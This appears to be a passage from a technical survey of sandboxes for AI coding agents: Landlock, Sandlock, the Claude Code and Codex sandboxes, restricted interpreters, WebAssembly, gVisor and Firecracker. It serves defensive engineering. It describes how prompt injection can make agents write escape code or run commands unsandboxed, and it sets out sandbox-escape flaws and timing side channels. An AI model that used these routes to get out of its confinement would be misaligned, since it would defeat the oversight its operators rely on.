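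A Landlock ruleset allows access to a file if a rule on that file or any directory above it allows the access. If a process has several rulesets, every one of them must allow the access, and so must the ordinary permission check. Suppose the harness first allows reading and writing in the work folder, then adds a second ruleset that allows only reading there. The script can then read files in the folder but not write to them. If a third ruleset allowed reading the whole home folder, the script still could not open the private key, because the first two rulesets do not allow it.

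Permission to use a folder in Landlock also covers everything inside it, so one ruleset cannot allow the home folder and exclude `.ssh` inside it. The harness therefore has to list the folders to allow, and Salaün recommends choosing them as far down the folder tree as possible.

The kernel checks the file it has found rather than a name in the program's memory, so a program cannot evade the check by swapping the name afterwards. The kernel also refuses to move or link a file into another folder if the process would gain more rights over it there.

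Support for other kinds of action arrived gradually:

| Linux version | What Landlock gained |
|---|---|
| 5.13 | Reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files |
| 6.2 | Cutting files short |
| 6.7 | TCP ports |
| 6.12 | Signals, and UNIX sockets without a path |
| 7.0 | Restricting all threads of a process at once |
| 7.1 | UNIX sockets with a path |
| 7.2 | UDP ports |
| 7.3 | Setting `no_new_privs` in the same step as the restriction |

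Some of Landlock's later additions closed serious gaps. Before Linux 6.2, a script that Landlock barred from writing to a file could still truncate it to zero length. Since 6.12, a harness can forbid the script from signalling any process outside its sandbox, which stops it from killing the parent that enforces its timeout. Since 7.1, the harness can also stop the script from connecting to ssh-agent's socket.

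### What Landlock still leaves out

In Linux 7.3, Landlock cannot restrict several operations on a file's attributes, including `stat`, which reports its size and dates, and `chmod`, which changes its permissions. The sales script cannot open the private key, but it can find out that the key exists and its size. Because the key belongs to the user, the script can also make it readable to every other account on the machine.

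Landlock's network rules specify ports but not addresses, so a rule that allows connections to TCP port 443, which secure websites use, allows them to any server listening on that port. Landlock also doesn't cover protocols that don't use TCP or UDP ports, such as ICMP, which `ping` uses.

Files that a process opened before it restricted itself stay open with their old rights. An inherited terminal is particularly dangerous because, on older systems, a process could use it to insert keystrokes that the user's shell would then run as commands outside the sandbox. Modern kernels normally require administrator rights to insert keystrokes this way, and Bubblewrap's `--new-session` option also protects against the attack.

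Landlock in Linux 7.3 also cannot stop a process from creating a user namespace. Salaün's October 2026 documentation describes rules that can, and others that limit which Linux capabilities a process may use. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026) does not include these rules in its list of changes, so they probably belong to Linux 7.4. That version was still in testing in mid-November 2026 and due around 20 December, according to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026). Until then, a harness can block the relevant calls with seccomp.

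The sample code in the Landlock documentation should be used with caution in a harness. It drops any restrictions the running kernel doesn't support and continues with the rest. If the kernel has no Landlock at all, it prints a message and returns without an error. This is reasonable for a program that restricts itself as an extra precaution, but a harness that relies on Landlock to confine unreviewed code should refuse to start when restrictions are missing.

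### Sandlock: kernel rules plus a supervisor

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp in a sandbox for agents on developers' machines. Wang and Zheng designed it for agents that may run dozens of short commands a minute, usually without administrator rights, when nobody knows in advance what those commands will be. They assume that the code inside the sandbox may be hostile but that the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's own software are sound.

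Before a command starts, Sandlock turns the rules it can already decide, such as which folders the command may read, into Landlock rules or a seccomp filter, which the kernel enforces on its own. For rules that depend on what the command does, such as which address it connects to, a seccomp filter pauses the call and passes it to a supervisor in the parent process. If neither method can enforce a rule without a race condition, Sandlock refuses the operation. It also refuses to run on kernels older than 6.12, where it would have to drop some of its protection.

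Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once, before the command starts, and keeps the addresses. When the command tries to connect, the supervisor checks its own copy of the requested address and makes the connection itself on a duplicate of the command's socket. This avoids the races that Garfinkel found. Sandlock can also send web traffic through a local proxy that checks the method, host and path of each request, but for encrypted traffic the command has to trust a certificate that the sandbox supplies.

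#### Tightening the rules during a run

Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests afterwards often does not. A developer can give Sandlock a function to call on selected events, and that function can cut off the network for the rest of the run when the test program starts. The function receives the command's arguments, and Sandlock freezes every process that could alter them while the arguments are being inspected. Wang and Zheng warn that a name such as `curl` in those arguments is only a signal, because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own. The protection comes from the restriction the function then applies.

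#### Undoing changes to files

Sandlock can keep a command's file changes separate from the real files. The supervisor redirects each write to a separate folder, and when the command reads a file, it gets the changed version if there is one and the original otherwise. At the end, the developer can inspect the changes and merge or discard them. If an agent's clean-up step deleted the home folder by mistake, the deletion would exist only in the separate folder. This works only for files. Sandlock cannot take back a network request that has already been sent, so it would not have saved PocketOS's database.

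#### Stages with different rights

A command may legitimately need private data, material from strangers and a way to communicate. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because an instruction hidden in the material can make an agent send the data out. Sandlock lets a developer split a task into stages, each in its own sandbox, and connect them with pipes. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first stage is allowed to read a secret file and prints its contents, and the second converts the text to capitals. An attacker who took over the second stage could not open the file and would have only the text that came through the pipe.

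Sandlock limits what each stage can reach but not what it writes into the pipe, so a hijacked stage can still pass misleading data to the next one. The developer also has to find a sensible way to divide the work into stages, and separate sandboxes do not help if one stage needs all three things.

#### The tests

Wang and Zheng first ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforces its rules, and all ten passed. Sandlock allowed reading and writing inside the permitted folders and denied both outside them. It allowed a connection to a listed host and refused one to an unlisted host. It let one stage read a private folder and blocked its neighbour from doing so. It refused to start processes beyond a limit of four, and it ended a program that tried to exceed 64 MB of memory. These checks confirm that the rules take effect in plain cases, but none tested an attempt to get around the sandbox with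 a race, a link or an unusual system call.

The speed tests used a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Over 20 runs, the tiny program `echo` took a median of about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, 5 more than without it. Docker took 44 times as long, or roughly 260 milliseconds. An agent that makes 200 calls would therefore spend about 1 second on them in Sandlock and 53 in Docker. These Docker figures are for starting a new container for every command, and a harness that keeps one container for the whole session incurs the startup delay only once.

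How much Sandlock slows a running program depends on how often its supervisor has to act. The database Redis handled about 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, which is within the normal variation between runs. Docker reached about 76 per cent of the unsandboxed speed. When the supervisor had to handle every message, the median time for a 256-byte request and its reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matters to an agent whose calls to a model take between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, but it would noticeably slow a program that exchanges thousands of small messages a second.

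Python, make, Node.js and pytest all ran unchanged in Sandlock once it allowed access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng have not tested the many less common tools that agents use. They built Sandlock themselves, ran every test on one machine and call the evaluation preliminary, so the figures show that the approach can be fast but don't measure how well it resists attack.

Some of Sandlock's limits are weaker than the kernel's own. Sandlock counts the memory a program requests through certain system calls, and Wang and Zheng recommend cgroups against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources. They recommend a small virtual machine instead when one machine runs hostile code from many customers.

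### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code began without an operating-system sandbox. It could read files freely but asked for the user's approval before writing, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic attributes users' 93 per cent approval rate to inattention, or approval fatigue, which appeared within weeks. The company suggests that the requests, which were meant to provide oversight, may have reduced it for some users. Experienced users switched to automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked.

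Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside it, commands can read files and write within the project folder, but by default they cannot use the network. Users no longer have to approve actions within those limits, which cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent. This figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevents. Users could now give each remaining prompt more thought, but Anthropic has not reported whether they judge those prompts better.

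The defaults prevent damage to files outside the project better than they protect secrets. A faulty clean-up step cannot delete the home folder, because that folder is outside the project. But reading is allowed, so the sales script can open the private key. The script cannot send the key to an attacker while the network is blocked, but it can still leak the key by printing it. If the user approves a connection for another purpose, the key can leave that way too. A developer who wants to protect secrets also has to block the script from reading them.

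A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can cause that process to run a command unsandboxed.

Other attacks took effect before the sandbox or the user could stop them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. In the simplest, an attacker put a settings file in a project, with a command for Claude Code to run automatically. When a developer opened the project, Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the answer before processing such files.

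OpenAI's Codex uses much the same boundary. In the 2025 versions, its usual setting allowed commands to read files and write within the project folder, but blocked network access. Codex enforced these limits with Seatbelt on macOS and with Landlock and seccomp on Linux. According to Bolin's description of the Codex agent loop, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user connects from other suppliers run outside it and need their own safeguards.

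### How close this comes to least authority

All these mechanisms reduce ambient authority, but what remains is still ambient, so any program in the sandbox can use it. For example, a sandbox might have access to the package registry and to a project folder containing source code, customer data and a token for publishing packages. The agent's own script can use all of these, and so can every test and every package's installation code, although most need only a few source files. A jail would not have stopped Hardy's compiler from overwriting the billing file, because both would have been inside it.

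How close a sandbox comes to least authority therefore depends on how much access its builder allows. The bubblewrap command for the sales script allows one data file and no network, which is close to the minimum the script needs. A sandbox around a whole coding session must allow everything that any step might use. If starting a sandbox takes only a few milliseconds, a harness can give each command its own. With Landlock, the harness could apply one ruleset for the project to itself, then add a narrower one in the child process before each command. The kernel allows 16 layers of rulesets, which is plenty as long as the harness starts each command itself, rather than each command starting the next.

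Landlock rules can only be tightened, so neither the sales script nor the harness can widen them if the script turns out to need rates.csv. The harness can restart the script with a broader ruleset, or it can open rates.csv itself, outside the sandbox, and pass the script the descriptor. Landlock checks reading and writing when a process opens a file, not each time it uses the descriptor, so the script can read that file without gaining access to any others. The descriptor works as a capability, while Landlock removes the ambient authority that would otherwise make it unnecessary. The script still shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, so a kernel flaw could defeat the confinement.

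## Restricted interpreters and WebAssembly

Jails, system-call filters and Landlock all act when a process makes a system call. An interpreter can restrict a Python script earlier, because it carries out each of the script's operations. If the interpreter has no way to open a file, the script cannot open the private key, even if the kernel would allow it. This restriction needs no administrator rights and works the same on Linux, macOS and Windows. But the script often shares a process with the interpreter and the developer's own program, and then a bug in the interpreter can expose everything that process can access.

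Some designers start with a full language and forbid its dangerous parts. Others start with a language that cannot access the host (the machine and program that run the script) and add only the host operations that a task needs.

### Forbidding parts of Python

smolagents' local executor starts with full Python. Python normally turns a script into a syntax tree, in which `total = price * 2` becomes an assignment with two branches, the name `total` and a multiplication. It then compiles the tree and runs the result. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* explains that the executor instead walks the tree itself, one operation at a time, and raises an error if it meets an operation it has no rule for. It also refuses to import any module that is not on a list. In version 1.13.0 the list held eleven standard modules, such as `math`, `re` and `datetime`, and the developer could add more.

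The list controls which names a script can import, but the script can reach other Python objects through the ones it imports. The harmless-looking `random` module, for instance, holds a reference to `os`, which can run shell commands. The executor must also block this route to `os` and every similar one.

The executor also walks only the script's own syntax tree. When the script calls a function in a permitted library, that function runs as ordinary Python with all the permissions of the process. Hugging Face gives the example of a script that could use Pillow, an image library, to fill the disk with thousands of pictures. If a developer permits pandas, a library for working with tables, so that the sales script can total its column, the script can also use pandas to download data from web addresses and open any file the user can read.

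Researchers have found ways out of the executor more than once. In July 2025, *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, described a flaw in version 1.14.0 that let attackers use permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. Less than six weeks after that entry, GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, listed a second escape, which affected every version before 1.21.0. In March 2026, *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reported that the second fix was incomplete in a development version of 1.25.0. INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 2.1 out of 10 under the newest scoring system and 6.3 under an older one. Hugging Face now states that the executor is not a security sandbox.

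These flaws show how hard it is to confine a language that wasn't designed for it. The executor's developers have to find every route from a permitted object to a dangerous one, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. New releases of Python or a permitted library can add routes. An allow-list helps less here than in a system-call filter, because a permitted module can lead to objects that are not on the list.

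According to NVD's *CVE-2025-9959 Detail*, the entry for the second escape, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. This requires no tampering with the model, which Hugging Face assumed was necessary when it described a targeted attack as unlikely in its documentation for version 1.13.0.

NCC Group, a security consultancy, advises against adding modules to the list. It recommends using the generated Python for logic, arithmetic, text handling and tool calls, and writing a separate, restricted tool for each database or online service the agent needs.

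### Starting with nothing

Monty, the interpreter whose time budgets exclude host calls, contains no code that opens a file, connects to a server or starts a process, and its scripts cannot call compiled libraries. Pydantic distinguishes leaving out such code from blocking an operation, since Monty has no operation to block. When a script calls `open`, the interpreter passes a description of the request to the host, which determines how to handle it.

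A developer gives a script abilities one at a time, as functions. In one of Pydantic's examples, the host supplies `get_price`, which looks up a product in a price table. When the script runs `get_price('B2') * 2`, the host finds the price, 12.0, and the script returns 24.0. The script can get a product's price through the function but has no access to the table.

The host can also share an object while exposing only some of its parts. In Pydantic's example, the script can see a bank account's owner and balance and call `withdraw`, but it cannot call `close`, which the developer did not list. If a permitted method returns another object, the call fails unless the developer has also written a policy for that object. This prevents indirect routes like the one from `random` to `os` in ordinary Python.

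To give a script files, the developer mounts a folder at an invented path. A harness could run the sales script like this:

```
with (
    MountDir(mode='read-only', host_path='work', virtual_path='/data') as folder,
    Monty() as workers,
    workers.checkout() as session,
):
    total = session.feed_run(script, mount=folder)
```

Monty opens the work folder once, when it creates the mount, and looks up every later path relative to that open directory handle. The script can read `/data/sales.csv`, but it cannot use `..` or a link to get outside the folder, even if another program swaps folders during the lookup. Monty also gives the script only virtual paths, which do not reveal the folder's location on the real disk. The harness could give the script even less access by reading `sales.csv` itself and passing the text to the script.

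#### What the developer can give back by mistake

Pydantic guarantees that a script can reach only what the developer gives it, but not that those things are safe to give. Host functions run with the full authority of the host process. If a developer supplies a `read_file(path)` function that opens any path it receives, the script can use it to read the private key. The function is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A `read_sales()` function that takes no path and always opens the same file avoids this problem.

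Even a narrow function must check its arguments. The sample `withdraw` function subtracts whatever amount it is given, so a script could withdraw -70 and increase the balance by 70. Pydantic wrote the example to show how access lists work and warns developers to treat arguments from a script as untrusted input.

#### How well the interpreter has held up

Monty's protection depends on its interpreter being free of exploitable bugs. Pydantic has tested this with public contests, and in the first round someone broke out in less than 48 hours. Pydantic fixed the flaw and rechecked nearby code marked "unsafe". Monty is written in Rust, where "unsafe" marks code whose memory safety the compiler cannot guarantee. Another participant, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE, found a weakness in the virtual file system, but it was not enough to steal the contest's secrets.

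The second round began on 30 May 2026 and offered $10,000 for reading a secret file or environment variable. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped. A third round followed in August, with a bounty of up to $20,000. The result is encouraging, but contestants find only the flaws they look for. Before the second round, Pydantic acknowledged that 1.5 million requests had not covered every possible attack.

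The consequences of an escape depend on where the interpreter runs. Prefect, which makes the agent software FastMCP, chose Monty because it starts in microseconds inside another program and needs no extra infrastructure. Prefect co-sponsored the second round and acknowledged in Pydantic's announcement of it that an escape from an embedded interpreter compromises the host.

Pydantic's Python package runs Monty in a separate worker process instead. The worker starts with an empty environment, so it does not inherit the key for the model service. But no seccomp filter or container confines the worker, so code that escaped Monty would have the user's permissions and could open the private key by its path. A harness can reduce this risk by restricting the worker with Landlock or seccomp.

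An attacker who takes over a worker could also see later sessions, because the host reuses each worker for up to 1,000 sessions by default. Pydantic advises developers to use a new worker for every session when callers do not trust one another. The host treats all messages from a worker as untrusted and checks their contents and size. Similarly, when smolagents runs code on another machine, it accepts results only as JSON by default, because loading data in Python's `pickle` format can run code on the host.

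### Confining modules within one program

A script often includes code from several suppliers, and a single sandbox gives all of it the same authority. In an object-capability language, each part of a program can use only the objects it holds references to, so the parts can have different authority within one process.

Joe-E is a subset of Java with a verifier that rejects source code that breaks certain extra rules (Mettler, Wagner and Close, *Joe-E*). Java already prevents a program from turning a number into a reference. Joe-E also bans native code, because it could ignore Java's rules, and the Java feature for reading another object's private fields. Global variables may hold only data that cannot be changed, since any part of the program could use a capability stored there.

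Java's standard library also lets every program open files by name. Joe-E's developers therefore reviewed the library and allowed only the functions that respect capabilities, a process they call taming. They had to remove `getParentFile`, for example, because a program holding one file could call it repeatedly to reach the root of the disk. Another function opens a named file inside a given folder. This is safe unless the program supplies no folder, in which case Java treats the name as a full path. Joe-E replaces the function with one that checks for a missing folder argument.

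With taming, as with smolagents' import list, one function allowed by mistake can undo the confinement. Mettler and colleagues call this a substantial weakness. A security review of an earlier project, a browser built with the language E, found that its developers had accidentally allowed several unsafe functions. Joe-E's developers examined each function before allowing it and left out any they were unsure about, but they concede that they may have missed something.

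In Joe-E, a reviewer can sometimes determine what a component can do from its interface alone. Suppose an image viewer accepts plug-ins that take a list of bytes and return a picture, and that the plug-ins cannot store anything between calls. A malicious plug-in can return the wrong picture, but it cannot send data over the network, change a file or carry information from one image to the next. The same reasoning would apply if a harness ran the sales script as a function that takes the text of sales.csv and returns a number. A plug-in can still loop forever, because Joe-E does not limit processor time or memory.

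Hardened JavaScript applies the same approach to a language in which borrowed code is unusually common. Van Cutsem's *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps* cites a 2018 estimate from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, that 97 per cent of the code in a modern web application comes from its packages. In ordinary JavaScript, any of those packages can change shared built-in objects. Van Cutsem describes a module called Bob that replaces `push`, the function that adds an item to a list, so that another module's log silently stops recording entries.

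Hardened JavaScript freezes the built-in objects so that no module can alter them. It can also run each module in a compartment, which has its own global variables and no access to files or the network unless the host grants it. LavaMoat, a tool built on this system, puts each package in its own compartment and reads a policy file that lists what the package may use. If a package whose policy allows only the console tries to load the file-system module to steal credentials, LavaMoat blocks it.

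The compartment does not protect an object that the program shares with Bob. If Bob receives the whole log object, he can write false entries, replace its `write` function or empty the list that `read` returns. To prevent this, the programmer has to freeze the log, make `read` return a copy of the list, and give Bob an object that only lets him read the log.

LavaMoat can generate the policy file automatically from what each package appears to need. This saves a lot of work in an application with a thousand modules, but a developer who accepts the file without reading it may also approve access that a malicious package could abuse. A separate tool from LavaMoat's developers blocks packages' installation scripts unless the developer has approved them, because those scripts run before the application and its compartments exist.

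### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and many other languages. A runtime, either a web browser or a standalone program such as Wasmtime, translates the instructions into machine code and runs them. Compiling to WebAssembly lets developers confine existing programs without rewriting them in a restricted language.

A WebAssembly module normally keeps its data in a linear memory, a single block of bytes numbered from zero. The module cannot use the machine's real memory addresses. When it reads from position *a*, the runtime adds *a* to the real address where the block begins and ensures that the read stays inside the block. Suppose the block has 256 pages of 65,536 bytes, or 16,777,216 bytes. Reading four bytes from position 16,777,214 would run two bytes past the end, so the runtime stops the module. No position refers to the harness's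 memory, even though the module and the harness may share a process.

The runtime keeps the module's machine code and return addresses outside linear memory. An overflow bug in a C program can still overwrite the program's data in linear memory, but it cannot insert machine code or redirect a return. An attacker who exploits the bug may be able to misuse any function the module holds, so it matters which functions the host has supplied.

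A module cannot make system calls. It can only call functions that the host gives it at the start, called imports, and a module without any imports can do nothing but compute. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of imports for files, clocks and other services, so that developers do not have to invent their own. It handles files much as Capsicum does. The host opens a folder before the program starts and passes it the handle, and the program opens files relative to that handle. For a version of the sales script compiled to `total.wasm`, the command in Wasmtime would be:

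```
wasmtime run --dir work::/data total.wasm
```

The program accesses the work folder as `/data` and has no handle for the folder that holds the private key. It can change the files in the work folder unless the host makes the handle read-only.

Python runs in WebAssembly too, through Pyodide, a version of the standard Python interpreter compiled to the format. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) described a critical flaw in mcp-run-python, a Pydantic package that used Pyodide to run code for agents. The package left open Pyodide's bridge, which lets Python code use JavaScript objects. A script could use it to alter the surrounding JavaScript program and take over the server. WebAssembly's memory checks did not prevent this, because the script called functions the host had made available. The remedies given in GCVE (2026) are to disable the bridge or move the code into a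 separate container.

Developers can also run a restricted interpreter inside WebAssembly. Willison compiled Monty to WebAssembly and ran it in a browser (*Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*). A script that broke out of Monty would still be confined to WebAssembly memory and would need a second flaw to reach the browser. Pydantic warns that its WebAssembly workers are not separate processes, so a crash in the JavaScript engine can still affect the host.

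### Why the clock is an authority

Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, showed that memory checks in software do not fully protect secrets in a shared process. Modern processors save time by predicting which way a program will branch and running that code early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded may stay in the cache, a small, fast memory.

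A runtime may check whether a position is within a script's memory before reading from it. A hostile script can request many valid positions, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then request an invalid one. The processor may read the secret byte there before it finishes the check, and use the byte to choose which other piece of data to load into its cache. The runtime never gives the script the byte, but the script can work it out by timing its own memory reads to find which piece of data is in the cache.

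The script needs a precise clock for this. Suppose a read from the cache is 100 nanoseconds faster than one from main memory. If the clock moves in steps of 100 microseconds, one measurement usually won't show the difference. But the script can repeat the measurement about 1,000 times, until the differences add up to one step of the clock, so a coarser clock slows the attack but does not prevent it.

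After the disclosure, browser makers reduced the precision of their timers. They also temporarily withdrew a feature that let threads share memory, because one thread could serve as a clock by counting continuously while another took measurements. Cloudflare, which runs many customers' scripts within one process, advances a script's clock only when the script performs input or output.

Chrome's developers went further and put different websites in separate processes. In 2019 the team behind V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, concluded that the only effective defence was to keep sensitive data out of any process that runs untrusted code. A harness can do the same by running the script in a separate process that never loads the private key. Processes still share hardware, so this separation greatly reduces the risk but also depends on protections in the kernel and processor.

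Reading the time is therefore an authority that the host can grant or withhold. Pydantic calls the clock "a weak capability" because a script can use it to measure elapsed time. Monty's sessions can read the real clock by default, one of the few authorities they start with. The developer can fix the clock at one instant, say 9:30 on 1 January 2026, which also stops Python's high-precision timers. This would not affect the sales script, but a script that needs today's date would get the wrong one.

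Freezing the clock does not close the covert channel through processor load, because the program receiving the signal has its own clock. A host function can also reveal the current time, for example by returning it along with its result.

### What these designs cannot run

Monty runs only part of Python. Scripts cannot define their own exception types or use third-party packages. These limits are deliberate, and according to the podcast Talk Python, Monty will never support the full standard library. Models learn from ordinary Python, so they will sometimes write code that Monty rejects, and the agent then has to call the model again to rewrite it. The sales script can avoid this by splitting each line at the commas and adding up the numbers.

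Native packages, which contain compiled machine code, are harder to handle. They include NumPy and pandas, two of the most common Python packages for working with data. smolagents can support them only by running them as ordinary code, outside its restrictions. Monty and Joe-E exclude native code. A WebAssembly runtime can run a native package only if somebody has compiled it for WebAssembly, as Pyodide's developers have done for NumPy and pandas. A less common package may need weeks of work or depend on a system function that WebAssembly lacks.

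Build tools cause the most trouble for a coding agent. Compilers, package managers and test runners constantly start other programs, and WASI has no standard way to do that. If a host function starts a native compiler on the script's behalf, the compiler runs outside the language's restrictions with the authority of the host process.

Language-level isolation suits agents that write short scripts to combine the results of tools. FastMCP uses Monty for this. Monty can also save a script's state to disk while it waits hours or days for a person's approval, then resume from the same point, which the standard Python interpreter cannot do. The host has to protect the saved file from tampering, because the file includes the script's resource limits and Monty does not check who produced it. An agent that installs packages and compiles projects needs isolation that also covers machine code, and can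 use an interpreter like Monty only for the scripts that connect those steps.

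## Separate kernels: gVisor and virtual machines

Seccomp, namespaces and Landlock all rely on the host's kernel to enforce their rules, but the code they confine still makes system calls to that kernel. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of C behind them, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), a programmer's overview. If the code behind one permitted call has a flaw that lets a program overwrite kernel memory, the sales script could use it to gain administrator rights and remove all three sets of restrictions.

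The flaw would also expose the other containers on the machine. Docker isolates containers with namespaces, cgroups and a seccomp filter, but they all share one kernel. As *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out, a kernel bug in one container therefore affects all of them.

A stricter filter leaves fewer system calls to attack, but it also breaks programs. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Firecracker* that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation from 2015 needed 224. They also cite research that found only 3 per cent of kernel bugs in frequently used code, so blocking rare calls helps out of proportion to their number. Still, a sandbox for compilers and package managers has to leave much of the kernel accessible.

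gVisor and virtual machines both give the sandbox its own kernel. That kernel handles the script's system calls, so the host's kernel receives a smaller set of simpler requests. gVisor runs the second kernel as an ordinary program, while a virtual machine relies on the processor to isolate its kernel from the host.

### gVisor: a kernel in an ordinary process

Google developed gVisor, whose main component is a program called the Sentry. gVisor's documentation describes the Sentry as an application kernel that handles system calls, signals, memory and threads. When the sales script makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and passes it to the Sentry. Systrap, the default interception method since 2023, uses the seccomp verdict that skips a call and sends the thread a signal.

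What happens next depends on the call. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, describe three routes in the version they tested:

- If the script asks for the time, the Sentry can answer by itself.
- If the script opens sales.csv, the Sentry asks a separate helper process, the Gofer, which opens the file if the sandbox's configuration permits it and passes back a descriptor.
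- If the script then reads the file, the Sentry makes its own call to the host's kernel and hands over the result.

The Sentry also runs its own network software, which exchanges raw packets with a virtual network device, so the host's kernel does not process the script's connections in the usual way.

In 2019 the Sentry supported 211 of Linux's 319 system calls but needed only 55 from the host, and a seccomp filter blocked any others. gVisor's engineers had identified `open` and `socket` as common routes of attack, so they designed the Sentry to work without either. The 2026 overview by shayon.dev gives the number of host calls as about 70.

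An attacker normally needs two flaws to escape. The first, in the Sentry, gives control of an ordinary process, but seccomp filters still restrict that process, according to gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023). The second must be in the part of the host that those filters leave open. Researchers have found security flaws in the Sentry, but it is far smaller than Linux and is written in Go, which prevents many memory errors.

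The Sentry imitates Linux incompletely, so a program may fail if it needs a missing system call or depends on some detail of how Linux behaves. Wang and Zheng mention that this causes trouble for build tools, which coding agents use frequently.

### What gVisor slows down

Interception makes each system call slower, by an amount that depends on the route. Young and colleagues measured these times in 2019, using a mode that ran the Sentry with hardware virtualisation:

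| Operation | Ordinary container | gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Simple call that the Sentry answers itself | 0.29 µs | 0.63 µs |
| The same call, passed on to the host | 0.29 µs | 5.96 µs |
| The same call, passed on to the Gofer | 0.29 µs | 45.5 µs |
| Opening and closing a file in the Sentry's own memory | 2.40 µs | 28.4 µs |
| Opening and closing a file outside the sandbox | 2.40 µs | 518 µs |

These figures are out of date because they predate Systrap, as do those in gVisor (2021), which reported 800 nanoseconds per intercepted call, against 70 for a native one. They still show which kinds of program gVisor slows most. The sales script opens a few files and then computes in its own memory, so it would lose a few milliseconds at most. In 2019, an installation that opened 10,000 small files would have spent about 5 seconds opening and closing them, compared with 0.02 seconds in an ordinary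 container. Importing Python libraries from outside the sandbox usually took two to four times as long.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) gives more recent figures from a gVisor set-up for agents in healthcare. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40 per cent to sequential file reads. Users would hardly notice, because those agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, and a call to it took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Slower file access would matter more for an agent that runs large test suites.

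Loading libraries can delay an agent far longer than starting gVisor does. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) start gVisor sandboxes from snapshots, which are saved copies of a running sandbox's memory. Restoring a snapshot took 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte. Importing any one of three common Python libraries from disk took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds. When the machine first had to download a container image with all three, the sandbox took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the libraries.

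Sivaraman and colleagues then replayed code that an agent had written for 1,084 data-analysis tasks. Snapshots with the right libraries already loaded cut total start-up time from 1.23 hours to 0.14 and total running time from 4.40 hours to 3.35. A harness that uses snapshots has to take them before any user's data or untrusted code enters the sandbox, because every copy starts with whatever was in memory when the snapshot was taken.

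### Virtual machines and Firecracker

A virtual machine, or guest, contains a complete kernel. The processor runs the guest's instructions directly but translates every memory address through a table that the host controls, so the guest cannot address the host's memory. When the sales script makes a system call, the guest kernel handles it. The host intervenes only in operations the guest cannot finish alone, such as reading a disk.

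Two pieces of host software handle those moments. On Linux, a part of the kernel called KVM manages the processor's virtualisation features. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, imitates the disks, network cards and other devices the guest expects. QEMU, a long-established monitor, had more than 1.4 million lines of code in 2020 and could imitate over 40 devices. A flaw in the code that imitates any device the guest can use may let the guest take over the monitor.

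Amazon built a much smaller monitor, Firecracker, for Lambda, a service that runs customers' functions on shared machines. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust in 2020 and offered only network and disk devices, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. People call the machines it creates microVMs. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, also uses Firecracker, according to *Tracekit Box*.

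When the sales script reads sales.csv in a microVM, the guest kernel uses its own file system to find which disk blocks hold the file. Firecracker receives a request for those blocks and reads them from a disk image on the host. Agache and colleagues chose this design over sharing a host folder because file systems are large and complex, and a guest that can request only blocks cannot reach most of the host's file-system code. The harness therefore has to copy sales.csv into a disk image or send it over a connection.

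Firecracker's designers assume that an attacker may control the guest kernel. To escape the virtual machine, the attacker also needs a flaw in Firecracker, KVM or the processor. An attacker who exploits a flaw in Firecracker is still confined, because a program called the jailer sandboxes each Firecracker process before the guest starts. The jailer uses `chroot`, gives the process its own PID and network namespaces, removes its privileges and installs a seccomp filter. In 2020 that filter permitted 24 system calls and 30 device-control operations. The list can be this short because Firecracker does one narrow job. A flaw in KVM could still bypass the jail, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

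Running the script in a Firecracker virtual machine also makes a timeout more reliable. Killing the Firecracker process ends everything in the guest, including any job the script scheduled for an hour later.

Guests on one machine still share its hardware. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a 2023 study of Firecracker in which one variant of the Medusa attack leaked data between microVMs, even though it failed without virtualisation. Agache and colleagues recommend several protections against such leaks, including switching off the feature that lets two threads share a processor core. Slowdowns caused by neighbours are easier to prevent. In memory tests reported in *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), containers and gVisor sandboxes competed for a lock in the host's memory allocator and slowed down under load. A Firecracker guest took its memory from the host at the start, and its neighbours hardly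 affected it after that.

Kata Containers runs each container in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, while developers continue to build and start containers with their usual tools. According to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), Kata Containers uses more memory and starts more slowly than Docker.

### Start-up, memory and throughput of virtual machines

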